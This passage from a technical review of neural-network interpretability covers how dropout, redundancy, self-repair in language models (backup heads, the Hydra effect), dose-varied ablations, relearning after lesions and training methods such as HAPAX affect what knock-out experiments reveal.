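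For networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, found that dropout adds a penalty proportional to the sum over units of ‖*u*_i‖²‖*v*_i‖², where *u*_i and *v*_i are a unit's outgoing and incoming weights. The penalty tends to make this product equal for all units. If the inputs are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1, and the network fits the data exactly, the product is also the increase in squared error from knocking out the unit. Under these conditions, penalising the weights in this way is the same as penalising the sum of the error increases from knocking out each unit separately.

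The equivalence between dropout and weight decay does not hold in deeper networks. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, give an example with two inputs and two hidden units in which every weight is 1. For the input (1, −1) and the target 8, the intact network outputs 0 and its squared error is 64, but the average squared error under dropout is 54. The difference, which is the dropout penalty, is −10, and no form of weight decay could produce a negative penalty. They also prove that dropout can lead to negative weights when the target is the sum of the inputs, and regard this as arguably a form of co-adaptation that dropout creates.

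The penalty also does not capture everything dropout does in training. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) reports an experiment that trained recurrent language models by averaging several random draws of dropout at each step. Averaging leaves the penalty unchanged and reduces only the noise in the updates, yet it made the models worse. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) finds that in very wide two-layer networks the penalty persists only at learning rates too small to be practical. For a deep network trained in the usual way, neither account guarantees that dropout has reduced the damage from a given knock-out, so a researcher has to measure the effect.

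### Large language models

Most large language models no longer use dropout in their main training run. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and to no reported dropout in recent open models such as Meta's LLaMA. The evidence is weaker for the leading commercial models of 2026 because companies seldom publish their dropout rates.

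Dropout mainly guards against overfitting, and these models have little chance to overfit. *No Train No Gain* (2023) explains that developers have so much text that even the largest models are typically trained on it only once. Srivastava and colleagues had already found that the benefit of dropout on digits grew with the amount of data up to a point and then declined.

Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two sizes of another language model, Pythia, with and without dropout for a single pass through the data. The models trained without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Dropout is still useful in later training on small datasets, and they used it when they trained BERT further on questions for more than one epoch.

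They also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, while a second worked equally well on both. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, though they did not look for these copies. If they are right, knocking out one copy in a dropout-trained model would leave the others in place, so the fact would seem not to depend on any one part of the network.

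Dropout matters for the experiments on GPT-2 small by Li and Janson and by Huang, because the model was trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1. Whether dropout also causes other parts of a network to make up for a missing one is a separate question. But even if knocking out a part of GPT-2 hurts performance only slightly, the same may not hold for newer models trained without dropout.

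## Redundancy and self-repair

A trained network can keep or regain a function after losing a part in three ways. In redundancy, another part already does the same work. In self-repair, a part that added little before adds more as soon as the first one is gone, without any change in the weights. In relearning, the network fails at first and recovers the function through further training. Redundancy and self-repair keep the knock-out cost *K* low, whereas relearning leaves *K* high and lowers only the recovery cost *F*.

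### When either part will do

Consider three tiny networks, each with two parts, A and B. Each should output its input *x*, which is 0 or 1.

- In the *duplicates* network, A and B both output *x*, and the network outputs the larger of the two.
- In the *backup* network, A outputs *x*, B outputs *x* minus A's output, and the network adds them.
- In the *unused copy* network, A and B both output *x*, but the network multiplies A by 1 and B by 0 before adding them.

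When *x* is 1, the networks give these outputs:

| Network | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Without A, B held at its intact value | Without A, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unused copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both the duplicates network and the backup network, each part scores zero when knocked out alone, as in the overdetermined example earlier. No combination of knock-outs can distinguish the two networks, even though B always outputs 1 in the duplicates network and outputs 0 in the backup network until A fails. Knocking out A while holding B at its intact value, which researchers call freezing, reveals the difference because it prevents B from responding.

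Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy by knocking out pairs of units in the first hidden layer of their digit network. Units 4 and 16 showed the largest excess of joint damage over the sum of their separate effects. The network still recognised more than half of all 6s without either unit 12 or unit 19, but stopped recognising them when both were removed. Joint improvements could also exceed the sum of the separate ones. Knocking out unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points and knocking out unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16.

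Removing two units together can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. This excess damage may mean that the two units carry the same features, but it can also occur when they share none. Suppose a network scores the right digit 1 point above the runner-up, and two units with quite different information each add 0.6 to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 0.4 and a right answer, while removing both leaves −0.2 and a wrong one. The effects on the lead add up exactly, yet accuracy drops only when both units are removed. A measure that changes smoothly, such as the loss or the score itself, gives better evidence of redundancy, though the loss is also somewhat curved, so its changes may not add up exactly either.

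### Direct and total effect

Self-repair concerns the difference between what a part adds and what the network loses without it, so it needs a more precise definition. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) borrow two quantities from causal inference in *The Hydra Effect*. Let *Y* be the intact network's output on some input, and let *Z* be a part whose value the researcher changes to *z*′.

Total effect = *Y*(*Z* = *z*′) − *Y*

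Direct effect = *Y*(*Z* = *z*′, all other parts held at their intact values) − *Y*

The total effect is what an ordinary knock-out measures, since later parts are free to respond. The direct effect leaves out every response.

In a transformer, the direct effect is easy to calculate. The last step divides the residual stream by a scale *S*, which grows with the size of the stream, and then gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The network turns these logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, so is each logit:

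logit = Σ_i (*c*_i · *w*) / *S*

Here *c*_i is the output of part *i*, and *w* is a fixed list of weights for the token. If *S* stays fixed, setting a part's output to zero removes that part's term from the sum. A researcher can therefore compute every part's direct contribution from a single run of the intact network.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit when a part is knocked out, minus the change in that part's direct contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and knocking it out lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the backup network above, knocking out A has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0, so self-repair is 1. In the duplicates network, both effects are 0, so there is no self-repair.

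The definition suits parts that affect the output directly. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they affect the output through later layers. For such parts, the difference between the two effects mostly measures how much the knock-out disrupts later layers.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They were explaining how GPT-2 small completes the sentences that Li and Janson later used, in which the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average.

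Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, and others steer later heads away from the repeated name. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the loss when the model is wrong.

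"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The researchers knocked out attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. When they knocked out the name movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads that normally did little copying on these sentences began to copy the name. They called these heads backup name movers. Mapping the circuit after a knock-out will therefore identify different parts than mapping it in the intact network.

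Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this effect on their own set of sentences, where the right name led by 2.57 logits. Removing all three name movers reduced the lead only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Knocking out both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from knocking out each group separately.

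The contribution of 0.57 shows that the backups were already doing part of the task. Rushing and Nanda also observed them copying names in more general text without any knock-out. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on one kind of sentence and may not be a fixed role.

### The Hydra effect, and whether dropout causes it

According to McGrath and colleagues, Wang's group suspected that dropout was responsible. This is plausible because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small with dropout, which disables random units throughout training and so could lead the network to develop substitutes.

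McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and knocked out one layer at a time using values from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of a knock-out was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because a knock-out should also disrupt later layers.

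Two kinds of response explained the difference. In some cases, a later attention layer raised its contribution to the model's preferred token. In the main example, knocking out attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, but notes that the comparison is imperfect because the repair is incomplete. In the other response, late blocks of ordinary units, which normally push the preferred token's score down, pushed it down less after the knock-out. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost score. The balance shifted with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the response came from the blocks of ordinary units.

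McGrath and colleagues say that their result disproves the dropout explanation. It shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, and Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in Llama-7B, one of the models for which Meta reported no dropout. But these results don't rule out that dropout contributed to self-repair in GPT-2 small. The models differ in size and training data, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers instead of single heads. Testing whether dropout contributed would require retraining GPT-2 small without it and looking for backup heads.

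If dropout isn't the general cause, it is unclear why networks compensate for a kind of damage that doesn't occur in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without presenting evidence, that training occasionally breaks a part by accident, which would reward networks that can do without it.

### How much each mechanism repairs

Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text instead of narrow tasks. In several families of models, they knocked out single heads by replacing their outputs with values from unrelated text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

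One mechanism requires no substitute at all. When a head predicts the right token, its output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The final normalization then divides by a smaller scale *S*′, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer,

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution at the original scale. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale has repaired 0.19 of the lost 0.5. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 99% with averages and on all of them with zeros.

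Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were extreme, and they treat the result as rough. In places they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The other mechanism is *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This drop accurately measures the head's net contribution, because the later unit was already cancelling the other 0.7.

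Rushing and Nanda found that a few units often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 units in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, though which unit helped most varied with the text. Rushing and Nanda don't estimate how much of the repair anti-erasure accounts for overall, because small changes in the set-up could alter the figure.

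Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give a fuller breakdown for the names task. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the name and divided the repair exactly into weaker suppression by heads like the negative name movers, larger contributions from all the other parts, and normalization. With ten heads gone in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Other parts supplied 0.51 of it and weaker suppression 0.32, which leaves about 0.14, or 14%, for normalization. Suppression in the intact model was only 0.41 logits, so weakening it further could add little more repair. With twenty or more heads gone, the other parts contributed at least twice as much as weaker suppression.

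Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The top-ranked heads contribute different amounts in different models, so the researchers removed enough heads from each to lose 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, repaired about 0.55 logits and ended up slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, repaired only about 0.12. Before the removal, suppression was 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had much less to release. Its other heads also compensated less.

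These figures come from one task, but they show that the same knock-out can do almost no harm in a small model and significant harm in a large one, even when the heads contribute equally. Much of the research on backup heads has used GPT-2 small, so larger models may repair themselves less than that research suggests.

### Finding backups by removing the main parts first

A researcher who doesn't know which heads are backups cannot find them with ordinary single knock-outs. Gong and colleagues prove that combining knock-outs with measurements of each part's output and the effect of small changes to it can also fail. For example, the backup network above could have another part, C, that always outputs 0 and feeds into the same sum. In the intact network, B and C both output 0, removing either changes nothing, and a small change in either would have the same effect on the network's output.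 Any score based on these three measurements therefore gives B and C the same value, even though B takes over when A fails and C does nothing.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate in two states. The researcher first supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then follows these steps:

1. Knock out the candidate alone and measure how much the model's output changes.
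2. Knock out the primary set and record the output.
3. Knock out the candidate as well and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 3.

B scores 1 − 0 = 1, and C scores 0. A part that matters equally in both states also scores 0, however important it is.

Gong and colleagues measure change over all the possible next tokens, so the method needs no list of right answers. If *v*_t is the change in the logit of token *t* and *p*_t its probability in the intact model, the size of the change is the weighted variance

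Σ_t *p*_t (*v*_t − *v̄*)², where *v̄* = Σ_t *p*_t *v*_t

averaged over inputs. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged and therefore counts as zero.

The score was tested on whether it ranks the eight known backup heads of GPT-2 small above the other 133 candidates. It ranked a random backup head above a random other head with probability 0.941, where guessing gives 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring the candidates only after removing the name movers reached 0.758, which is lower than 0.941 because this method also picks up heads that were already important before the removal.

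Two controls support the method. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage as the name movers and changed the output by a similar amount. Using 16 of these as the primary set gave a value of only 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. They also removed the name movers while freezing the eight top-scoring heads at their intact outputs. This reduced the right name's lead by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for freezing the known backups and 0.27 for freezing random heads, though the random figure varied widely. Frozen heads cannot respond to the removal, so this is direct evidence that their response produced the repair.

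The ranking test is somewhat generous, because researchers had identified these backups by a similar before-and-after comparison. A simple measure of how much each head's direct contribution to the right name grew did even better, at 0.971, though it requires knowing the answer. Results were weaker in other circuits, where the score agreed in sign with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

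The method also depends on the researcher's choice of primary set. Shapley values avoid that choice by averaging a part's effect over many different groups, but they take far more computation.

### Is repair a response, or was it there all along?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later parts of an intact network constantly oppose an earlier one, and that knocking out the earlier part releases this opposition rather than triggering a new response, as the terms "backup" and "repair" suggest. Earlier studies could not test this because they compared only two states, with the part and without it, and two points cannot distinguish a part that switches on after a loss from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

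Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two units, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict. If a core unit's activity is *a* on a statement and *a*′ on its partner, let *m* be the average of the two and Δ = *a*′ − *a*. The researcher then sets the unit to

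*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2)Δ

Any replacement value *v* has a dose λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ. The dose is 1 for the intact network, 0 when the unit carries no information about the verdict, and −1 when the unit has its partner's value.

Ordinary knock-outs give very uneven doses. Suppose a core unit's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing it with 4, the average over the data, is a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −2, which pushes the verdict further toward false than the false statement's own activity would. For another pair with activities of 5 and 4, the same two replacements are doses of −1 and −9. If the response to a given dose is fixed, these uneven doses alone would make self-repair look irregular across prompts, and Rushing and Nanda did find it irregular.

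At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later direction contributes to the right verdict, by giving it the activity it has on the partner statement and recording how far the right answer's lead falls. They found that the contribution *E* approximately follows a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes independently of the core, and γ is how strongly the core influences it. A direction with negative γ is called a *counterweight*, and one with positive γ is called a *relay*. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the direction lowers the right verdict's lead by 2 in the intact network and raises it by 1 at dose 0. A knock-out study would record this as 3 units of repair, although the direction follows the same formula in both cases.

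The backup network fits the same law. B outputs *x* minus A's output, so own is 1 and γ is −1, and the two cancel exactly at λ = 1. A part can therefore look dormant in the intact network and still compensate for changes in another part. The law rules out a part that stays off until the loss passes some threshold.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues also tested Wang's circuit in GPT-2 small, where their intervention could reach ten heads. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. They conclude that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported is the release of an influence already active in the intact model.

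Gong and colleagues' results partly support this. The backup heads' response grew steadily as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers. The size of γ also has some basis in the weights, since it correlated at 0.73 with how closely the weights a direction uses to read the stream match the weights the core uses to write to it. But this match predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific to γ.

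The general claim goes beyond the evidence. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and one answer position, and they say it is an open question whether the claim extends to other tasks, especially generating text. They chose directions whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays is little evidence about the rest of the network. They claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1, because the response levels off beyond full reversal. Replacing a unit with zero can easily fall outside that range, as the worked example shows. The lines also describe averages over many prompts, so variation between individual prompts remains unexplained. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not follow the law.

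The three studies also differ in how much of the response they attribute to normalization. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to it, compared with about 14% in GPT-2 XL and roughly 30% in Rushing and Nanda's study. Differences between the interventions probably explain part of the gap. Ahmad and colleagues moved one or two units towards values that occur naturally, which need not shrink the residual stream, while the other two groups removed the output of whole heads. Self-repair may well have one main mechanism for small, controlled changes and several for larger ones.

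### Relearning after a lesion

Relearning changes the weights, so the units that take over a function may have played no part in it before. Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, studied this in a VGG16 convolutional network trained simultaneously to recognise 1,714 people by their faces and to sort photographs into 423 kinds of object. They defined the face units as the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most damaged face recognition, and chose object units in the same way.

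Knocking out the face units cut face accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%, and knocking out the object units cut object accuracy from 52.34% to 21.19%. Miao and Dobs then trained the damaged networks further under two conditions. In one, they disabled the units only at the start, so the units could become active again. In the other, they kept the units disabled throughout, which is recovery training in the strict sense.

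Face recognition returned to its original level or better in both conditions, as long as the further training included faces. The network recovered fully even when both the face units and the object units stayed off. The recovery cost *F* was therefore about zero, although the knock-out had lowered accuracy by 62 points. This refutes the claim that the network needs those filters to reach its original accuracy. Meyes and colleagues' VGG-19 had also nearly recovered, to within 4 points of its original accuracy.

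To find out which units supported the recovered function, Miao and Dobs knocked out the original units again after the further training. When the object units had been free to recover, knocking them out again did about as much damage as before, so they had largely returned to their old role. The face units returned to their old role more fully when the network trained on both tasks than when it trained on faces alone. They suggest that reusing the old object units may be the quickest way to recover because object recognition is the harder task, and that strong competition between tasks makes a network rely more on task-specific units.

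When the face units had to stay off, face recognition did not take over the object units. Knocking out the object units still damaged object recognition about as much as in the original network. Miao and Dobs did not identify the units that had taken on faces, so they cannot say whether the network formed a new specialised group or spread the function more widely. Since they disabled filters only in the last convolutional layer, other layers may have taken over some of the face recognition. They propose knocking out face-selective units across all layers to test how far recovery can go.

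## Training without a feature that networks learn for themselves

When Miao and Dobs kept the face units of their network switched off, other units learned to recognise faces, and the same would probably happen in a new network trained without those units. To get a network without a learned feature, an experimenter therefore has to prevent the network from learning it.

There are several ways to try:

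- Penalise the feature in the training loss, as Leavitt and Morcos did with class selectivity.
- Remove the reward for learning it, by changing the data or the part of the loss that depends on it.
- Build in a device that does the same job, so that the network has less reason to learn the feature.
- Let the feature form, but only in weights chosen in advance, and delete those weights afterwards.

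Each of these methods also changes something else, so the experimenter has to check that the feature is really missing and that the method of keeping it out did not cause any other differences observed.

### Induction heads

The most thorough attempts concern *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. This depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. The induction head can then attend to a token that came after "Mrs". A network with one layer of attention cannot do this, because its heads receive information about each token but not about the one before it.

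*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. During the second appearance, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's score. Using random tokens rules out heads that rely only on which words tend to go together.

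The question was how much *in-context learning* depends on induction heads. In-context learning is everything a language model picks up from the text in front of it without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In their models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. A difference of 0.4 means that the right token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The one-layer models showed neither change.

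They then knocked out heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, across many stages of training. For each knock-out, they ran the model and recorded every head's attention proportions, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the proportions held at their recorded values. Holding the proportions fixed stops later heads from attending elsewhere in response, which removes one route for self-repair. It also hides part of the damage, because the earlier heads that mark each token with its predecessor affect induction heads through those proportions.

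In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Knocking out most other heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explain that damage to ordinary prediction makes tokens harder to guess, which leaves more for the context to contribute.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates this evidence as strong for small attention-only models, but as only suggestive about the majority of in-context learning in small models that also have blocks of ordinary units. The paper reports no knock-outs for its larger models, which have up to 13 billion weights. The case there rests mainly on induction heads forming at the same time as in-context learning jumps. The paper mentions a rival explanation, that the jump might happen when networks first learn to combine layers, which would make induction heads possible along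 with many other mechanisms.

A change of architecture gave some further support. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the "key" that it uses to find a token with the key of the token before:

*k*_j → *σ*(*α*) *k*_j + (1 − *σ*(*α*)) *k*_j−1

Here *α* is learned and *σ*(*α*) lies between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can do induction. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. This is the reverse of retraining without a feature, since it adds the ability to a network that lacked it. It shows that an architecture capable of induction is enough for the jump in in-context learning in these small models, but it doesn't rule out other ways for larger models to acquire in-context learning.

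"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, including abstract tasks. It described heads in a 13-billion-weight model that copied random sequences and also helped to translate or to match patterns of categories. Knocking out the heads in a finished network cannot fully test this idea, because they might matter as a stage in development. Yin and Steinhardt reported in 2025 that other heads, which signal which task the examples call for, matter more than induction heads in finished models, but that some of those heads seem to have started out as induction heads. If so, knocking out induction heads after training could make them look unimportant even if the network could not have developed without them.

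### Trying to block the heads directly

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) tried to train language models that never develop the usual induction heads. Their first attempts failed in ways that show why it is hard to stop a network from learning a feature.

The first attempt penalised the share of attention, averaged over all heads, that went to the token an induction head would choose. When the penalty was computed on random repeated sequences, the model learned to avoid this attention pattern on those sequences but still used it on ordinary text. When the penalty was computed on the training text, the pattern weakened everywhere, but the model could still copy random sequences because it had learned to get the same information from the position next to the penalised one.

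Next, in a model with 160 million weights, they reset the weights of any head whose score for the pattern rose above 0.3. The model formed about three times as many induction heads as it would have otherwise. When they also reset the optimizer's running record for those heads, training stalled and every head's score for the pattern rose.

In each case, any way of copying still lowered the loss, because about a third of the tokens in the training text can be predicted by copying. Each time the researchers blocked one way, the network learned another. The same objection applies to any penalty that targets the form of a feature while the feature remains useful.

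### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues therefore changed what the model was trained on. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads every token, but some tokens do not count towards the loss. Position *j* drops out if the pair made of its token and the one before has already occurred in the text:

(*x*_i−1, *x*_i) = (*x*_j−1, *x*_j) for some *i* < *j*

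In the text "Mr Dursley smiled. Mr Dursley left. Mr Potter stayed.", the second "Dursley" does not count because "Mr Dursley" has already appeared, but "Potter" does count.

One experiment compared two models with a billion weights, each trained on 41.7 billion tokens, one ordinarily and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7% of the tokens. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point gave more than 80% of their attention to the token that induction would pick, and they reached that level suddenly. Only one head in the HAPAX model reached it, and it did so gradually.

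Leaving out nearly a third of the training signal could hurt a model regardless of which tokens were omitted. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that left out the same number of tokens in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The loss on new text was 2.70 for the random control, 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for HAPAX. The choice of tokens therefore caused HAPAX's worse results, at least over that period. The researchers stopped the control at 5,000 of the 19,900 steps because of the cost.

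Induction did not disappear completely. The heads that mark a token with its predecessor are probably useful for other things, such as recognising words split into several tokens. When Şahin and colleagues fed the output of a trained layer containing such a head into an untrained network, the highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The random starting weights of some heads seem to bias them towards induction, which appears once they receive the right input.

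The HAPAX rule also trains the model against copying, whereas a neutral version would only give no credit for it. Whenever a token has appeared before, the next token counts toward the loss only if it differs from everything that followed that token earlier. In the example above, "Potter" counts and the repeated "Dursley" doesn't. The model can therefore lower its loss by giving a low probability to the word an induction head would predict. Two results fit this reading. Accuracy at repeating natural text fell as training went on, and six of the ten heads with the strongest induction pattern in the HAPAX model lowered the score of the token to be copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

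### What the HAPAX models could still do

The main test used 34 tasks that a model cannot generally solve by copying. Each prompt gives five examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new country. But some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran each task again with examples chosen so that the right answer never appeared among them. These are the average accuracies in percent.

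| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts about the world (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating words into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Questions about whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
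| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

On the usual prompts, the two models did about equally well overall. When the prompts did not contain the answer, HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a reliable difference. Both models started to improve on these tasks at about the same point in training, which counts against the idea that models improve on abstract tasks only after induction heads suddenly appear.

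The 22.1 against 15.1 result is weaker evidence that HAPAX models are better at abstract tasks. In these prompts, each answer usually follows the same mark, such as a colon. If the right answer is missing from the examples, it has not followed the colon before, and the HAPAX loss trains a model to expect such tokens. On ordinary prompts with few possible answers, the same expectation lowers accuracy, so neither version of the test is neutral between the two models. Judging the sentiment of a passage shows both effects. When the right answer was kept out of the examples, the ordinary model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, presumably because it copied one of the wrong answers, and HAPAX rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

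The word-form and translation tasks are the best guide, since the answer hardly ever appears among the examples and keeping it out changed almost nothing. HAPAX did at least as well on both, though some of its lead could come from making fewer mistaken copies. These results seem enough to conclude that strongly reducing induction heads did not take away this model's ability on tasks of this kind, but not that it helped.

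"National" with and without a space in front are different tokens, but their internal representations are similar, so such pairs still offer some reward for copying. A stricter variant of the experiment therefore also left out pairs that were merely similar to an earlier pair, which removed 52.5% of the tokens. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 89% lower than the ordinary model's. Its average on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, and to 12.8% with the answer kept out, both below the ordinary model. This could mean that the last remnants of induction matter, or that the model lost too much other useful training signal. Şahin and colleagues favour the second explanation and treat the variant as a stress test. The random control left out only 31.7% of the tokens, so it can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

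The main comparison uses one random seed for each kind of training. Two further seeds gave similar results: the HAPAX models had one and two heads above 80%, and the ordinary models had eight and nine. These runs used different hardware and a different number format. A pair of models with 2.8 billion weights, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, also showed a similar pattern. The HAPAX model scored 25.2% on the usual prompts and the ordinary model scored 23.0%. With the answer kept out, they scored 30.3% and 18.4%. All of these models are small, and their accuracy on many of the tasks is low.

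Şahin and colleagues re-examined the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In HAPAX models, this measure got worse over training even as performance on the abstract tasks improved. When they calculated it only at positions that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and the difference between it and the HAPAX model was not reliable. The measure mostly tracks copying, and induction heads do most of the copying in an ordinary model. The knock-outs in small models therefore still show what produces the drop in loss, but HAPAX undermines the inference from that drop to in-context learning in general.

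Knocking out just the two strongest of the heads that mark each token with its predecessor brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero. The same kind of knock-out did less damage to the HAPAX model, and less still to the model trained with the stricter variant. The ordinary model does need those two heads for the tasks, but a researcher who had only that model could easily have concluded that the tasks themselves require them.

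### Building the copying in

A network has less reason to learn a feature if its designer supplies the function. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copying device to the end of a language model. Normally the last layer gives a score to each token in the vocabulary. The added device instead scores the *positions* in the text so far and adds up the probabilities of positions that hold the same token. The model's prediction is a mixture of the two:

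*p* = (1 − *λ*) *p*_vocabulary + *λ* *p*_copy, with *λ* = *c*(1 − *s*)

The gate *c* is the weight the ordinary output layer gives to copying, and *s* is the weight the device gives to not copying because nothing in the text is suitable. If *c* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25, then *λ* is 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.1 from the vocabulary and 0.9 from the device then has a final probability of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. The model learns when to copy using only the usual loss on the next token.

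Among models with 1.7 billion weights, those with the device had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. (Godey and Artzi count a head as an induction head if it gives more than 30% of its attention to the right token, so their counts aren't comparable with the HAPAX ones.) The models with the device copied better and had lower loss on normal text. When they could attend to the whole text, they continued repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as the distance grew.

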